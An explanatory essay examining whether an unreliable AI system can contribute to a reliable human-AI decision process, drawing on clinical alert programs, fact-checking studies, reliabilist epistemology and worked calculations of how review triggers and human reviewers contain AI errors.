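# Can an unreliable AI be part of a reliable human-AI process?

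## What makes a human-AI process reliable or unreliable

In a human-AI process, people and an AI system together produce an answer, such as a diagnosis, a verdict on whether a sentence is true, or a decision about which patient to examine next. The reliability of the process depends on how accurate the AI system is, who sees its output, whether anyone checks it, and what happens when a person disagrees with it. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and clinical researchers have all studied whether the whole process can be reliable when the AI system is not.

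Hospital alarms show how this might happen. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, runs a program called Advance Alert Monitor in its Northern California hospitals. Every hour, a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. If the estimates are right, 92 out of 100 patients at that threshold will get through the 12 hours without either event. The model also misses about half of the patients who do deteriorate. Anyone who treated its alerts as final verdicts would often be wrong.

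At Kaiser Permanente hospitals with an automated warning program, an alert that a patient may deteriorate goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician, who decides what to do. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compared patients at hospitals with the program to patients elsewhere whose records would have set off an alert. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the program. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research gives the death rates as 15.8% with the program and 20.4% without it, and credits the workflow and the cooperation among staff as well as the software.

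The Kaiser case is only suggestive. Kaiser introduced the program hospital by hospital, mostly in an order that suited its implementation teams, so something other than the alarm may explain part of the difference. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials and found no clear effect of such predictive alarms on deaths, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. They stress that hospital surveillance is a care process with several steps, and that its effect may depend as much on the response as on the accuracy of the detection.

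Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argued that a human-AI process can be reliable even if the AI system on its own is not, provided that the rules and context of use limit the AI's influence on the final output. For example, low AI reliability might lead people to look harder at a case or pass it to someone else. Their argument rests on computational reliabilism, roughly the view that a computed result deserves acceptance when the process behind it usually gives adequate results. They made this argument in one paragraph and did not test it.

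### Basic terms

The *component* is the AI system alone, before anyone checks or changes its output. At Kaiser, it is the risk model. The *human-AI process* is the repeatable procedure by which people and an AI system produce a final output for a given task. At Kaiser, it includes both nurses and the physician as well as the model. The *protocol* is the rules that determine who sees what, in what order, and how the final output is produced.

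*Stand-alone reliability* is how often a component of a human-AI process would be right if its output were final. *Process reliability* is how often the final output of the whole process is right in the conditions in which people use it. The two are easy to confuse. In an account by Case Western Reserve University, Tarabichi, who led a randomised trial of a sepsis warning score, complained that recent studies had judged the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it.

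*Influence* is how much the final output would change if the AI's output changed. At Kaiser, a false alert leads to a chart review and perhaps a bedside visit, but not to treatment unless a physician agrees. If the AI misses a patient, the patient still gets the ward's ordinary care. The designers hid the scores from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they get too many alarms. A low score therefore could not directly reassure the staff, though the absence of a phone call might. A correct alert can bring a nurse to the bedside hours before a crisis. The arrangement is attractive because the AI's good outputs can affect care much more than its bad ones.

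A *review* is a person's check of an AI output before it takes effect. *Escalation* means sending a case to a person, a second person or a more expert one instead of accepting the current answer. A *trigger* is an observable sign, such as low confidence or disagreement, that starts a review or an escalation. *Scrutiny* is the time and effort a person puts into checking, whether or not a rule requires it. For example, a protocol can require a nurse to open a chart but can't ensure that the nurse reads it carefully. One reason to worry about scrutiny is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, without adequate checking.

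### Three ways for an AI system to be unreliable

"Unreliable" can mean several things, and a protocol that copes with one of them may do nothing about another.

The simplest way for an AI to be unreliable is to have a high average error rate. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a review of alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found that between 5.8% and 54% of alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* evaluated a widely sold sepsis alarm in two county emergency departments during 2023. Within a six-hour window, 7.6% of its alerts were correct and it caught 14.7% of the cases. The median warning time was zero minutes. The average error rate can be misleading here, because fewer than 4% of the 145,885 visits involved sepsis. An alarm that never went off would have been right about 96% of the time, slightly more often than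 the real one, but it would have missed every case.

A second kind of unreliability is making errors without warning. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a mathematics student who uses a free language model that makes plausible-looking mistakes and occasionally invents steps. The student can't tell wrong answers from right ones by how they look, and so has to check everything.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a fact-checking model they built at Google DeepMind to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. Low confidence was therefore a useful but incomplete warning, since these figures imply about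 236 errors in all, more than half of them outside the low-confidence group.

Other AI systems give good results only within a limited range of cases. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic voice comparison tool that works well on recordings of the right length and language, if the voice is not heavily disguised. Its accuracy within that range does not predict its accuracy outside it. Some systems check whether a case is within their range. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's use in two emergency departments, where nurses received the alerts and decided whether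 to notify a physician.

The remedy depends on the kind of unreliability. Sending low-confidence cases to a person helps only with errors the AI makes when its confidence is low. If the AI is reliable only within a limited range of cases, the process needs a person or a test that can recognise cases outside that range. If errors are common and not flagged by low confidence or anything else, almost the only options are to check every output or to use the AI only where its mistakes do little harm.

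### Basic protocols

Most arrangements are variants or mixtures of these:

- The AI advises and a person decides. A dermatologist who sees the label "malignant" beside a skin image and then makes the diagnosis works this way. The rule itself puts no limit on the AI's influence, which depends on how readily the dermatologist goes along with the label.
- The person answers first, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this order reduced over-reliance on AI.
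- The AI may only add cases for review. It can bring a patient to a nurse's attention, as at Kaiser, but cannot remove anyone from ordinary care.
- The AI decides unless a trigger fires. In one of the DeepMind experiments the AI's verdict stood for 1,638 sentences, and people's verdicts replaced it for the 280 with low confidence.
- Two people must confirm. Nobody acts on the AI's output until two people have agreed with it. This can stop a false alarm, provided that the second person does not simply follow the first, but it cannot recover a case that the AI missed.

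### Three tests of a process

The first test is whether the final output is right often enough for its purpose. How often is enough depends on the field, as does the acceptable balance between false alarms and missed cases. The second test is whether the people involved do better with the AI than without it. The third is whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the time people spend on review and second opinions, the paperwork, and any delay.

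A process can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose a radiologist reads 95 of 100 scans correctly. The hospital buys an AI system whose output turns out to be noise, and the radiologist learns to ignore it. The process is still right on 95 scans. If 95 is good enough, this is a reliable process with an unreliable AI in it, and the general claim is true, even though the hospital has paid for an AI that contributed nothing.

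The claim that an unreliable AI can be part of a reliable process faces a difficulty, because the surest way to limit the AI's influence is to remove it entirely. The claim is only interesting if the AI keeps some influence and that influence does more good than harm. Ferrario and colleagues write of an unreliable AI that *contributes* to a reliable process, which suggests they meant this version.

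A process can also improve on what people do alone and still be inadequate. People who get 40 cases in 100 wrong on their own and 30 wrong with an AI's help have improved a good deal, but they still make too many errors to be trusted with setting drug doses. To illustrate the burden that checking can add, Ferrario and colleagues return to their example of a forensic laboratory, where the examiner and the voice tool are both accurate and usually agree. Combining them helps slightly, but each extra round of checking takes up a scarce expert's time and needs documentation that will survive cross-examination, which can postpone hearings and lengthen the backlog.

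### Complementarity

Researchers often use a stricter standard than improvement on the human alone. *Complementarity* means that the human-AI process makes fewer or smaller errors than both the human alone and the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) give the same condition:

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

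L stands for loss, a measure of error such as the share of wrong answers. Suppose that on 100 cases the person alone gets 20 wrong, the AI alone gets 30 wrong, and the two together get 15 wrong. The condition holds by a margin of 5, because 15 is 5 less than the smaller of the separate losses, 20. If the two together got 25 wrong, they would do better than the AI alone but worse than the person alone, so the condition would fail.

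A human-AI team is complementary if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. When the AI is weaker than the person, any team that outperforms the person meets this condition. When the AI is stronger, a team can outperform the person and still do worse than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) criticises earlier studies in which explanations from an AI improved team performance, because the AI was significantly more accurate than both the person and the team. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have worked better. Complementarity is also uncommon: *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the share of studies in which the team fails to beat its best member at 70%.

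*Tree-Based Formalization* describes a 2022 model that sorts cases into types and assumes that, within each type, the team's loss lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's. The team therefore can't beat the better party on any single type, but it can beat both overall by relying on the person for some types and on the AI for others.

The DeepMind result follows this pattern. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI, a difference of about 30 correct verdicts. That raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone.

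Were those 30 verdicts worth it? At the study's averages of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours of human work, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. Against people alone the comparison looks quite different, since they would need around 420 hours for the full set and would make more mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues measure the gain from the better single party and subtract the cost:

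net gain = min{ L(human), L(AI) } − L(team) − λc

In this formula, c is the amount of resources the interaction uses, such as hours, and λ is the reduction in error that an institution requires per unit of c. Compared with using the AI alone, the 61 hours reduced error by 1.6 percentage points. Whether that reduction justifies the time depends on λ, which the institution chooses.

Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge. No team can beat an AI that is never wrong, but a person who accepts all its answers is still part of a perfectly reliable process. On a task with many possible answers, such as naming a rare disease, a person might get 60 cases in 100 wrong, an AI 70, and the two together 55. Complementarity holds, with the same margin of 5 as before, but the final output is still wrong more often than right.

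## The philosophical argument for judging the whole process

If complementarity does not settle whether a human-AI process is reliable, we need another way to judge it. Ferrario and colleagues look for one in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. They start from *process reliabilism*, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

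Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, compares a reliable way of forming beliefs, which usually produces true ones, to a vending machine that usually delivers the item the customer selected. Eyesight in good light is reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Because even a reliable process sometimes errs, a justified belief can be false. Goldman gave no exact cut-off for how reliable a process must be, because he thought the everyday idea of justification was vague, like "tall" or "expensive".

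Many philosophers are bothered that the theory makes a belief's justification depend on how reliable the process really is, whether or not the believer knows anything about its reliability. Two people could have identical experiences and beliefs, yet only one of them would be justified, because the other lives in a world full of mirages.

This is more of an advantage than a drawback for anyone who relies on computers. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but a large simulation has too many steps for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes *epistemically opaque*, meaning that the person relying on them does not know all the steps that matter to the result. If justification required that knowledge, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results.

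Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argued that scientists can look for signs of reliability outside the computation itself. They named four: verification and validation (roughly, tests of whether the program computes what it should and whether its results fit the world), robustness analysis (whether results survive changes in the assumptions), a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. They called this view computational reliabilism, and Ferrario and colleagues draw on it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, applies it to algorithms such as facial recognition, and treats the scientific and social setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm as part of the process.

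### From the AI alone to the human-AI process

Ferrario and colleagues build their argument on two definitions. Under the first, which covers an AI on its own, a person is justified in accepting the AI's output as adequate for a task if and only if the AI is reliable for that task. For a medical prediction, adequacy mostly means accuracy, but the prediction must also fall within the AI's intended scope.

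The other definition covers a human-AI process and applies to someone outside it, such as a patient, a manager or a regulator. That person is justified in believing that the output is adequate if and only if a reliable human-AI interaction produced it. For example, when a doctor reaches a diagnosis with an AI's help, whether the patient is justified in accepting it depends on how often diagnoses reached that way are right, not on how often the AI alone would be right.

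Ferrario and colleagues argue that it can be sensible to evaluate a doctor and a computer as a single process, because people do some of their thinking with the help of instruments, notes and colleagues. They regard each consultation as one instance of a repeatable procedure. The task, the protocol and the AI stay fixed, while different qualified people may take the human role. Reliability is a property of the procedure, since a single diagnosis can only be right or wrong.

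One definition applies to an AI alone and the other to a whole process, so an unreliable AI can be part of a reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues say this can happen when the protocol and the context of use limit the AI's "influence on the final team output". They add that low reliability can "trigger scrutiny, enforce escalation and review".

The reasoning is valid. A careless typist can work for a publisher whose books contain few misprints, if the proofreaders are good. But the remark about triggering scrutiny is incomplete. Low reliability shows only across many cases, and a reviewer sees one case at a time. If nobody knows that the AI is unreliable, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones, its low reliability won't lead reviewers to look more closely.

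### Evidence that a process is reliable

Computational reliabilists call the signs of reliability *reliability indicators*, and Ferrario and colleagues sort those for a human-AI process into three families:

- Performance. Does the team do better than the person or the AI alone? Do people override the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right? What happens to difficult cases, and do errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others?
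- Fit with the standards of the field. The AI should predict the thing that matters and not a poor stand-in for it. Someone should have tested the process in the conditions in which people will use it, and there should be rules for when not to use it.
- Institutional practice. This family includes training, clear roles, monitoring after deployment, incident reports, control over software updates, and a named person or body that answers for the results.

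No family guarantees reliability by itself, and how much each counts depends on the setting. Ferrario and colleagues provide a 14-item checklist for institutions that want to apply the scheme. A hospital would record, among other things, which cases are out of scope, what triggers an escalation, how staff handle disagreements with the AI, who may use it, and the separate error rates of the human, the AI and the team.

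Among the indicators, peer review and rules for abstaining make a process more reliable because they stop errors. Endorsement by respected users doesn't make a process more reliable by itself, though it may be a good sign that the process already is. An institution could therefore have many favourable indicators on record and a mediocre process, or a good process that nobody has documented.

Complementarity belongs to the performance family. Ferrario and colleagues call its role "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence of reliability but not what makes a process reliable. If a team has repeatedly outperformed both its members, that suggests the protocol helps each correct the other's mistakes, which gives an outsider a reason to accept the team's next answer.

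People also can't observe complementarity while making a decision, because measuring it requires the right answers, and a doctor who had those wouldn't need the AI. Measuring it also takes more record-keeping than measuring ordinary accuracy, because someone has to record what the person and the AI would each have answered separately. An institution can instead offer a patient a track record, as a surgeon can.

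At one important point, Ferrario and colleagues do not clearly separate evidence that the process is reliable from the fact that it is. They write that review can lead to instances of complementarity, which increase the degree of reliability of the process. On their own account, those instances should increase an observer's confidence that the process is reliable. Reviewers make the process itself more reliable by correcting errors.

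### The student, the examiner and the missing example

Only one of the three examples in Ferrario and colleagues' paper involves a plainly unreliable AI. In that example, a mathematics student called Jack makes a language model show intermediate steps and alternative calculations, tries extreme cases, and compares its answers with his textbooks and lecture notes. He often catches the model's mistakes, and the model sometimes leads him to notice his own. His classmate Lloyd has forgotten to do the homework and asks him for help at the last minute. According to Ferrario and colleagues, Jack's record gives Lloyd some reason to accept the answers.

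Even so, they rate the reliability of Jack's process as low. Its performance indicators are fairly good, but nobody has validated the model for this kind of mathematics, and no institution has endorsed it. The meaning of this rating is unclear, because a lecturer's endorsement would not make any of Jack's answers more correct. His process is reliable if he catches nearly every mistake, even though there is little evidence for it, and unreliable if he often hands in wrong answers. The example leaves this open, so it is not a clear case of a reliable process with an unreliable AI inside it.

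The forensic laboratory's process, by contrast, is highly reliable, which Ferrario and colleagues credit mainly to its institutional practices: a validated scope, rules for abstaining, peer review, proficiency tests for staff and control over software versions. But the voice comparison tool is also reliable within its validated scope, and the laboratory does not use it outside that scope, so unreliable outputs there have no influence. In the remaining example, a dermatologist uses a well-documented AI from a respected company, reviews the cases where the two disagree, and attends regular training. Nothing suggests that this AI is unreliable either.

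The argument still lacks an example of an unreliable AI that keeps some influence and contributes to a process that is clearly reliable. A separate debate offers a closer case. In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) discuss people who grow so used to an AI tool that they stop noticing it, as an experienced carpenter stops noticing the hammer. Such users might adopt the tool's mistakes without thinking. The philosopher Michael Wheeler had suggested designing AI tools so that their users always stay aware of them. Naeem and Hauser think this goes too far, partly because people can learn to use an unreliable technology in a reliable way.

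They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind person. An early version doesn't detect doors, so it stays silent and its users keep walking into them. One user, Amna, can't return hers. She decides to believe the device when it speaks and to conclude nothing when it is silent, and after a while she does this without effort. EarSpeak still misses doors, but the beliefs Amna forms with it are reliable. The device also has real influence, since she acts on what she hears. Kaiser Permanente's hidden risk scores protect ward staff in a similar way, but by rule instead of habit.

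Amna succeeds because the failures follow a simple pattern. Naeem and Hauser contrast this with a device that misses one table in a hundred, calls tables desks, or fails at random. Its user may never find a rule for when to ignore it. Another user, Saira, might notice a problem when the device doesn't report a table she knows is in her kitchen, but she would have no such check in an unfamiliar room. Naeem and Hauser require that users be in a position to notice when the tool stops working properly, even if they normally give it no thought.

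### Which process, and on which cases?

A nurse reads an alert at four in the morning and sends a colleague to the bedside. The process that produced this decision could be described as "nurses responding to alerts", "this nurse responding to alerts", or "tired nurses responding to alerts about surgical patients". Each description fits, and each may come with a different success rate. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and it has troubled reliabilists for decades. Unless something determines which description is right, there is no fact about whether the nurse's belief is justified.

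Ferrario and colleagues deal with part of the problem by specifying the task, the protocol and the AI. They do not argue the general point, and say only that several classic criticisms have received answers. Their approach seems reasonable for an institution, which has to describe its procedure somehow in order to run it, but it leaves open which cases to count.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, shows that a system's measured reliability depends heavily on which cases are counted. An image classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions misclassified 97% of the possible poses, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. It is therefore very unreliable over all the pictures someone might show it, but it may be very reliable over those it normally receives. Software that classified people as male or female from their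 faces was right about 99% of the time for white men but 65.3% of the time for the group with the lowest accuracy. Measured reliability also depends on the period. Sudden purchases of garden equipment helped software detect fraud before the covid-19 pandemic but not during it.

Buijsman proposes counting only cases that resemble the one at hand in both input and content. For inputs, this means comparing a white man's face mainly with other white men's faces. For content, if the AI's verdict is "hammer", the relevant cases are those where it reported a hammer or there really was one, so that misses count as well as false alarms. Buijsman adds that the reliability should come from something like training on cases of that kind and must not be an accident.

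Buijsman thinks reliabilists can't keep counting every case and just describe the process more narrowly, as "believing this AI about white men's faces". Most existing accounts of how to identify a process yield broad descriptions, such as "she believes it because the AI says so". One account allows narrow ones, but Buijsman argues that it makes them trivially narrow. Buijsman's own proposal also has a gap, because the range has to be fairly large but not too large, and there is no formula for setting it.

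For human-AI processes the choice of range has practical consequences, because a protocol can contain an AI's errors for one group and let them through for another. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients of a common type and 100 of a rarer type:

| | Doctor alone: errors | AI alone: errors | Team: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common cases | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 100 rarer cases | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| All 1,000 cases | 110 | 150 | 85 |

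Over all the patients, the team does better than either the doctor or the AI alone, but for the rarer type it makes two and a half times as many errors as the doctor alone. A patient of that type who accepts a diagnosis because of the team's overall record is relying on a figure that doesn't reflect its accuracy for patients like them. Ferrario and colleagues recognise this danger, and their checklist includes separate results for subgroups and a statement of the intended scope. That is a workable reply to the objection, but it means that anyone who calls a process reliable should also say for which cases and over what period.

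### Rare but grave errors

Humphreys raised the different problem that counting successes ignores how bad the failures are. He imagined a man, Roger, who looks at pictures and says whether they show cubes. Roger is almost always right, but once in a while he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that one such blunder should shake our confidence in Roger's other judgments about cubes, even though it barely changes his success rate.

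*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) applies the point to medicine. Suppose an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgments and an AI in 990 of 1,000, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's better record does not by itself make its verdict better justified. People have a fair idea of the mistakes an oncologist is likely to make, because they make similar ones themselves, but they lack that background knowledge about an AI.

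Weighting errors by severity removes part of the difficulty. Suppose one process makes 20 minor errors in 1,000 cases, and another makes four minor errors and one grave one. The second makes a quarter as many errors, but if a grave error counts as much as 100 minor ones, its total loss is 104 and the first's is 20. Ferrario and colleagues' framework allows such weights because it lets the measure of loss vary with the task. But weighting doesn't address Humphreys' other worry, that Roger never really understood what a cube was, as his hippopotamus suggests.

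Durán takes the objection seriously and offers four replies, each for a different source of error:

- The error may be a random glitch. Run the algorithm again under similar conditions, and if the same grave error returns, treat it as systematic. If it does not, it was probably bad luck, and the algorithm can keep its good name.
- Conditions may have changed. A face recognition system that worked well before people wore surgical masks has not become worthless. Its users should suspend their confidence until the masks come off or someone adapts the system.
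- The original grounds for confidence may have been wrong. Durán's example is software that claimed to pick out criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy, with no theory of crime behind it. When a better test of reliability becomes available, users have to adopt it and revise their opinion.
- Everyone may have overlooked something. NarxCare, an American system that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Here Durán relies on other people's scrutiny, which can override the earlier assessment. A physician who checked her medical history could have caught the mistake.

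Durán admits that these conditions probably won't cover every case. Rerunning the program could not help the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had worked every time before, but on this flight it failed to convert a 64-bit number to 16 bits. The replies also mostly concern what people should believe about an algorithm after it makes a grave error, which does little to help the patient it flagged.

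The NarxCare reply is the most interesting for human-AI processes because it defends the algorithm by adding a person. Durán describes it as a partial return to a human-centred epistemology. He concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using the algorithm, so physicians would check only critical ones, such as a flag for drug misuse. This is already a protocol in which certain outputs trigger a human review. It limits the harm from false flags, but it would not help a patient whom the system wrongly failed to flag.

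A reviewer should find errors like Roger's easy to catch, but only if they can see the input. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error *strange* if it results from a feature of the input that people cannot see or would think irrelevant, and if it would strike them as wildly wrong once they knew the truth. Nobody looking at a cube would accept "hippopotamus". But Rathkopf and Heinrichs also imagine an AI that diagnoses meningitis in a patient who has a brain tumour, and a doctor who reads only the AI's report would have no reason to find that diagnosis absurd. And because nobody can tell from the input when a strange error is coming, a rule that sends unusual-looking cases to a person may never be triggered.

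Humphreys also suggested counting an AI as reliable only if its output never differs from an accurate one by more than a set limit, δ. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite amount of testing can prove that a system will always stay within the limit. They add that enforcing it could mean rejecting a very accurate system that makes occasional bizarre errors in favour of one that makes more errors of a familiar kind. A review step may be a better compromise where a person can compare the answer with the original evidence, since it lets an institution keep the accurate system and still catch some of its bizarre errors.

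### What the patient has to know

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) lists three challenges to the theory. One is the transmission of *warrant*, which is roughly whatever entitles a person to a belief. A patient who receives a diagnosis usually knows nothing about the protocol behind it, so it is unclear why the protocol's reliability should justify the patient's belief. Another challenge is that the internal features of a computing system may be indispensable to its reliability. If so, external signs such as a good track record would not be enough. The third is that errors are hard to diagnose when nobody can see how the system works.

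Ferrario and colleagues respond to all three. On warrant, they require institutions to back claims of reliability with many indicators, published in a form that others can challenge. They treat knowledge of the AI's internal workings as useful but often optional. To deal with errors that outsiders can't diagnose, they rely on monitoring, escalation and control over updates. This works for failures that recur, since monitoring will eventually reveal them, but a new kind of failure won't appear in the records until it has happened to someone. The reply about warrant helps a patient who has read the checklist or trusts someone who has. But under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, a patient is justified whenever the process is reliable, even without meeting either condition.

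Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think responsible people need more than this. They agree that the whole process should be judged, and they fault the original version of computational reliabilism for attributing reliability to the computation alone. Their example is a rescue robot that police officers can send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may show the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator takes this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits is more cautious. One of them may be forming beliefs reliably while the other is not, even though the robot and the label are the same.

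So nobody can certify a protocol once for all users. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who does not know this could misread the map in a laboratory contaminated by something that is not solid. Ferrario and colleagues' checklist allows for differences between users, because it covers who may use the AI and what training they receive. But these differences make it harder to carry reliability over from a hospital with experienced staff to one without them.

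Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In a well-known example they borrow, you drive past a bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would mean a small fine, you may well count as knowing that it will be open tomorrow, but if being wrong would be disastrous, you don't seem to know until you have checked the opening hours. Some philosophers disagree and say that the stakes affect only what you should do, not what you know. On either view, a hospital should demand more of a process before acting on its output when a mistake could kill someone, so the dispute makes little difference there. Ferrario and colleagues leave the standard of adequacy to each field, which allows the threshold to vary with the stakes but doesn't specify what it should be.

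Lastly, Schmidt and Blatt hold that people who rely on a process responsibly need their own reasons to think it reliable. Few patients or police officers could gather such reasons, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifying institutions to do it for them. The certifiers would examine both the technology and the training its users receive. They would also need an account of the system's main components, the problems its developers foresee and the precautions those developers have taken. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree with Alvarado here, because nobody can tell what sort of errors to expect without some knowledge of the system's inner workings.

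This last objection does not refute the main claim, because an unreliable AI could be part of a reliable process even if no patient had good reason to trust that process. But a hospital hoping to persuade its patients needs evidence that its process is reliable, as well as a good protocol.

### From possibility to measurement

A hypothetical example shows how an unreliable AI could be part of a reliable process. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 cases, and an expert is right on 95% of any set of cases she reviews. The AI reports low confidence on exactly the 40 cases it gets wrong, and the protocol sends those to the expert. She gets 38 of them right, so the final output is right on 98 cases. Working alone, she would have reviewed all 100 cases and gotten 95 right.

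Now suppose that the AI reports low confidence on only 20 of its 40 errors. The expert gets 19 of these right, nobody checks the other 20, and the final output is right 79 times. The AI's accuracy, the expert's skill and the protocol are unchanged, but the hospital would have done far better without the AI.

Ferrario and colleagues' argument applies equally to both cases, so an institution cannot use it to determine which one it is in. To find out, someone has to count how often the AI's errors come with a warning, how often reviewers who receive the warning correct the error, and how often reviewers replace a right answer with a wrong one.

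## Calculations of how far a protocol can contain AI errors

Those three counts, together with the AI's error rate and the share of its right answers that go to review, are enough to calculate how often a process will be wrong. In one protocol, the AI's answer stands unless a trigger sends the case to a reviewer, whose answer is final. The AI errs at rate a, and the trigger fires on a share t_e of its wrong answers and a share t_c of its right ones. Reviewers err at rate r_e on the cases they receive where the AI was wrong, and at rate r_c on those where it was right.

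The final answer can then be wrong in three ways. The AI errs and the trigger stays silent, the AI errs and the reviewer errs too, or the AI is right and the reviewer replaces its answer with a wrong one. No case can fall under more than one of these, so their probabilities add up:

process error = a[(1 − t_e) + t_e·r_e] + (1 − a)·t_c·r_c

Suppose the AI is wrong on 30% of cases, and the trigger sends 95% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones to human reviewers. Reviewers make errors on 5% of the cases the AI got wrong and 3% of those it got right. Out of 10,000 cases, the AI gets 3,000 wrong, and the trigger misses 150 of them. Reviewers receive the other 2,850 and get about 143 wrong. They also receive 2,800 cases that the AI got right, and get 84 wrong. The total is about 377 errors, or 3.8%, with people reviewing 56.5% of the cases. If people handled every case themselves at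 the same error rates, they would make 360 errors, or 3.6%.

So an AI that is wrong almost a third of the time can be part of a process that is wrong less than one time in 25. People at the hospital or office would have done very slightly better without the AI, making about 17 fewer errors, but they would have had to look at 4,350 more cases.

Subtracting the people's error rate from the process's shows what decides the matter:

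a(1 − t_e)(1 − r_e) − (1 − a)(1 − t_c)·r_c

The term before the minus sign is the number of AI mistakes that nobody reviews and a person would have corrected, about 143 in the example. The term after it is the number of correct AI answers that nobody reviews and a person would have got wrong, about 126. If the trigger caught 96% of the AI's mistakes instead of 95%, the 143 would fall to 114, and the process would make about 348 errors, fewer than people alone and far fewer than the AI alone. For this to work, the AI needs to be better than people on the cases nobody checks, even if it isn't better in general.

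Two changes to the example raise the error rate much more. Suppose the AI's answer sways the reviewers, so they accept 30% of its mistakes instead of getting 5% of those cases wrong. The process error rises to 10.9%. Swayed reviewers might also spoil fewer of the AI's right answers, but that could prevent at most 84 errors, while the swaying adds about 710. Or suppose the reviewers are as good as before, but the trigger fires at the same 56.5% rate whether the AI is right or wrong. The workload is unchanged, but the process error is 15.1%.

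If the process may be wrong on at most 5% of cases, the three versions compare as follows:

| Version | Error | Reliable enough? | Better than people alone (3.6%)? | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trigger, independent reviewers | 3.8% | Yes | No, but close | Perhaps: about 260 reviews saved per extra error |
| Good trigger, swayed reviewers | 10.9% | No | No | Doubtful: about 6 reviews saved per extra error |
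| Uninformative trigger, independent reviewers | 15.1% | No | No | Doubtful: about 4 reviews saved per extra error |

An office that sorts routine correspondence might accept one extra error for every 260 reviews it saves, but one for every four would probably be too many in any medical use.

Even perfect reviewers cannot correct a mistake they never see, so the error rate can't fall below a(1 − t_e). This minimum is 1.5% with the good trigger and about 13% with the uninformative one. An institution using the uninformative trigger would therefore gain little from spending money on training its reviewers.

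These calculations hold the reviewers' error rates fixed, however bad the AI is. If reviewers check harder when they expect mistakes, r_e will fall as a rises, and the calculations will be too pessimistic about bad AI systems. They will be too optimistic if reviewers grow tired of checking.

### An AI that can only add cases

If the trigger for review doesn't fire, the AI's mistakes get through. A protocol that only lets the AI add cases for review avoids this problem for one kind of error, missed cases.

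Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 70 of them have cancer. The readers, who examine the X-rays without seeing any AI output, catch 56. The AI then checks the images the readers cleared and flags 4 of the 14 missed cancers. An arbiter looks at each flagged image and confirms 3 of the 4 cancers. Detection rises from 56 to 59, or from 80% to 84%.

Write h for the share of cancers the readers catch, f for the share of missed cancers that the AI flags, and c for the share of those flags that the arbiter confirms. Then

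detection = h + (1 − h)·f·c

Detection can't fall below h, because nothing after the plus sign can be negative. The rule gives neither the AI nor the arbiter any way to remove a case that the readers have found. If those 4 cancers were the only ones the AI could recognise, its stand-alone detection rate would be under 6%, and the process would still catch 59. This is close to the example that the philosophical argument lacked, of an unreliable AI whose influence does good.

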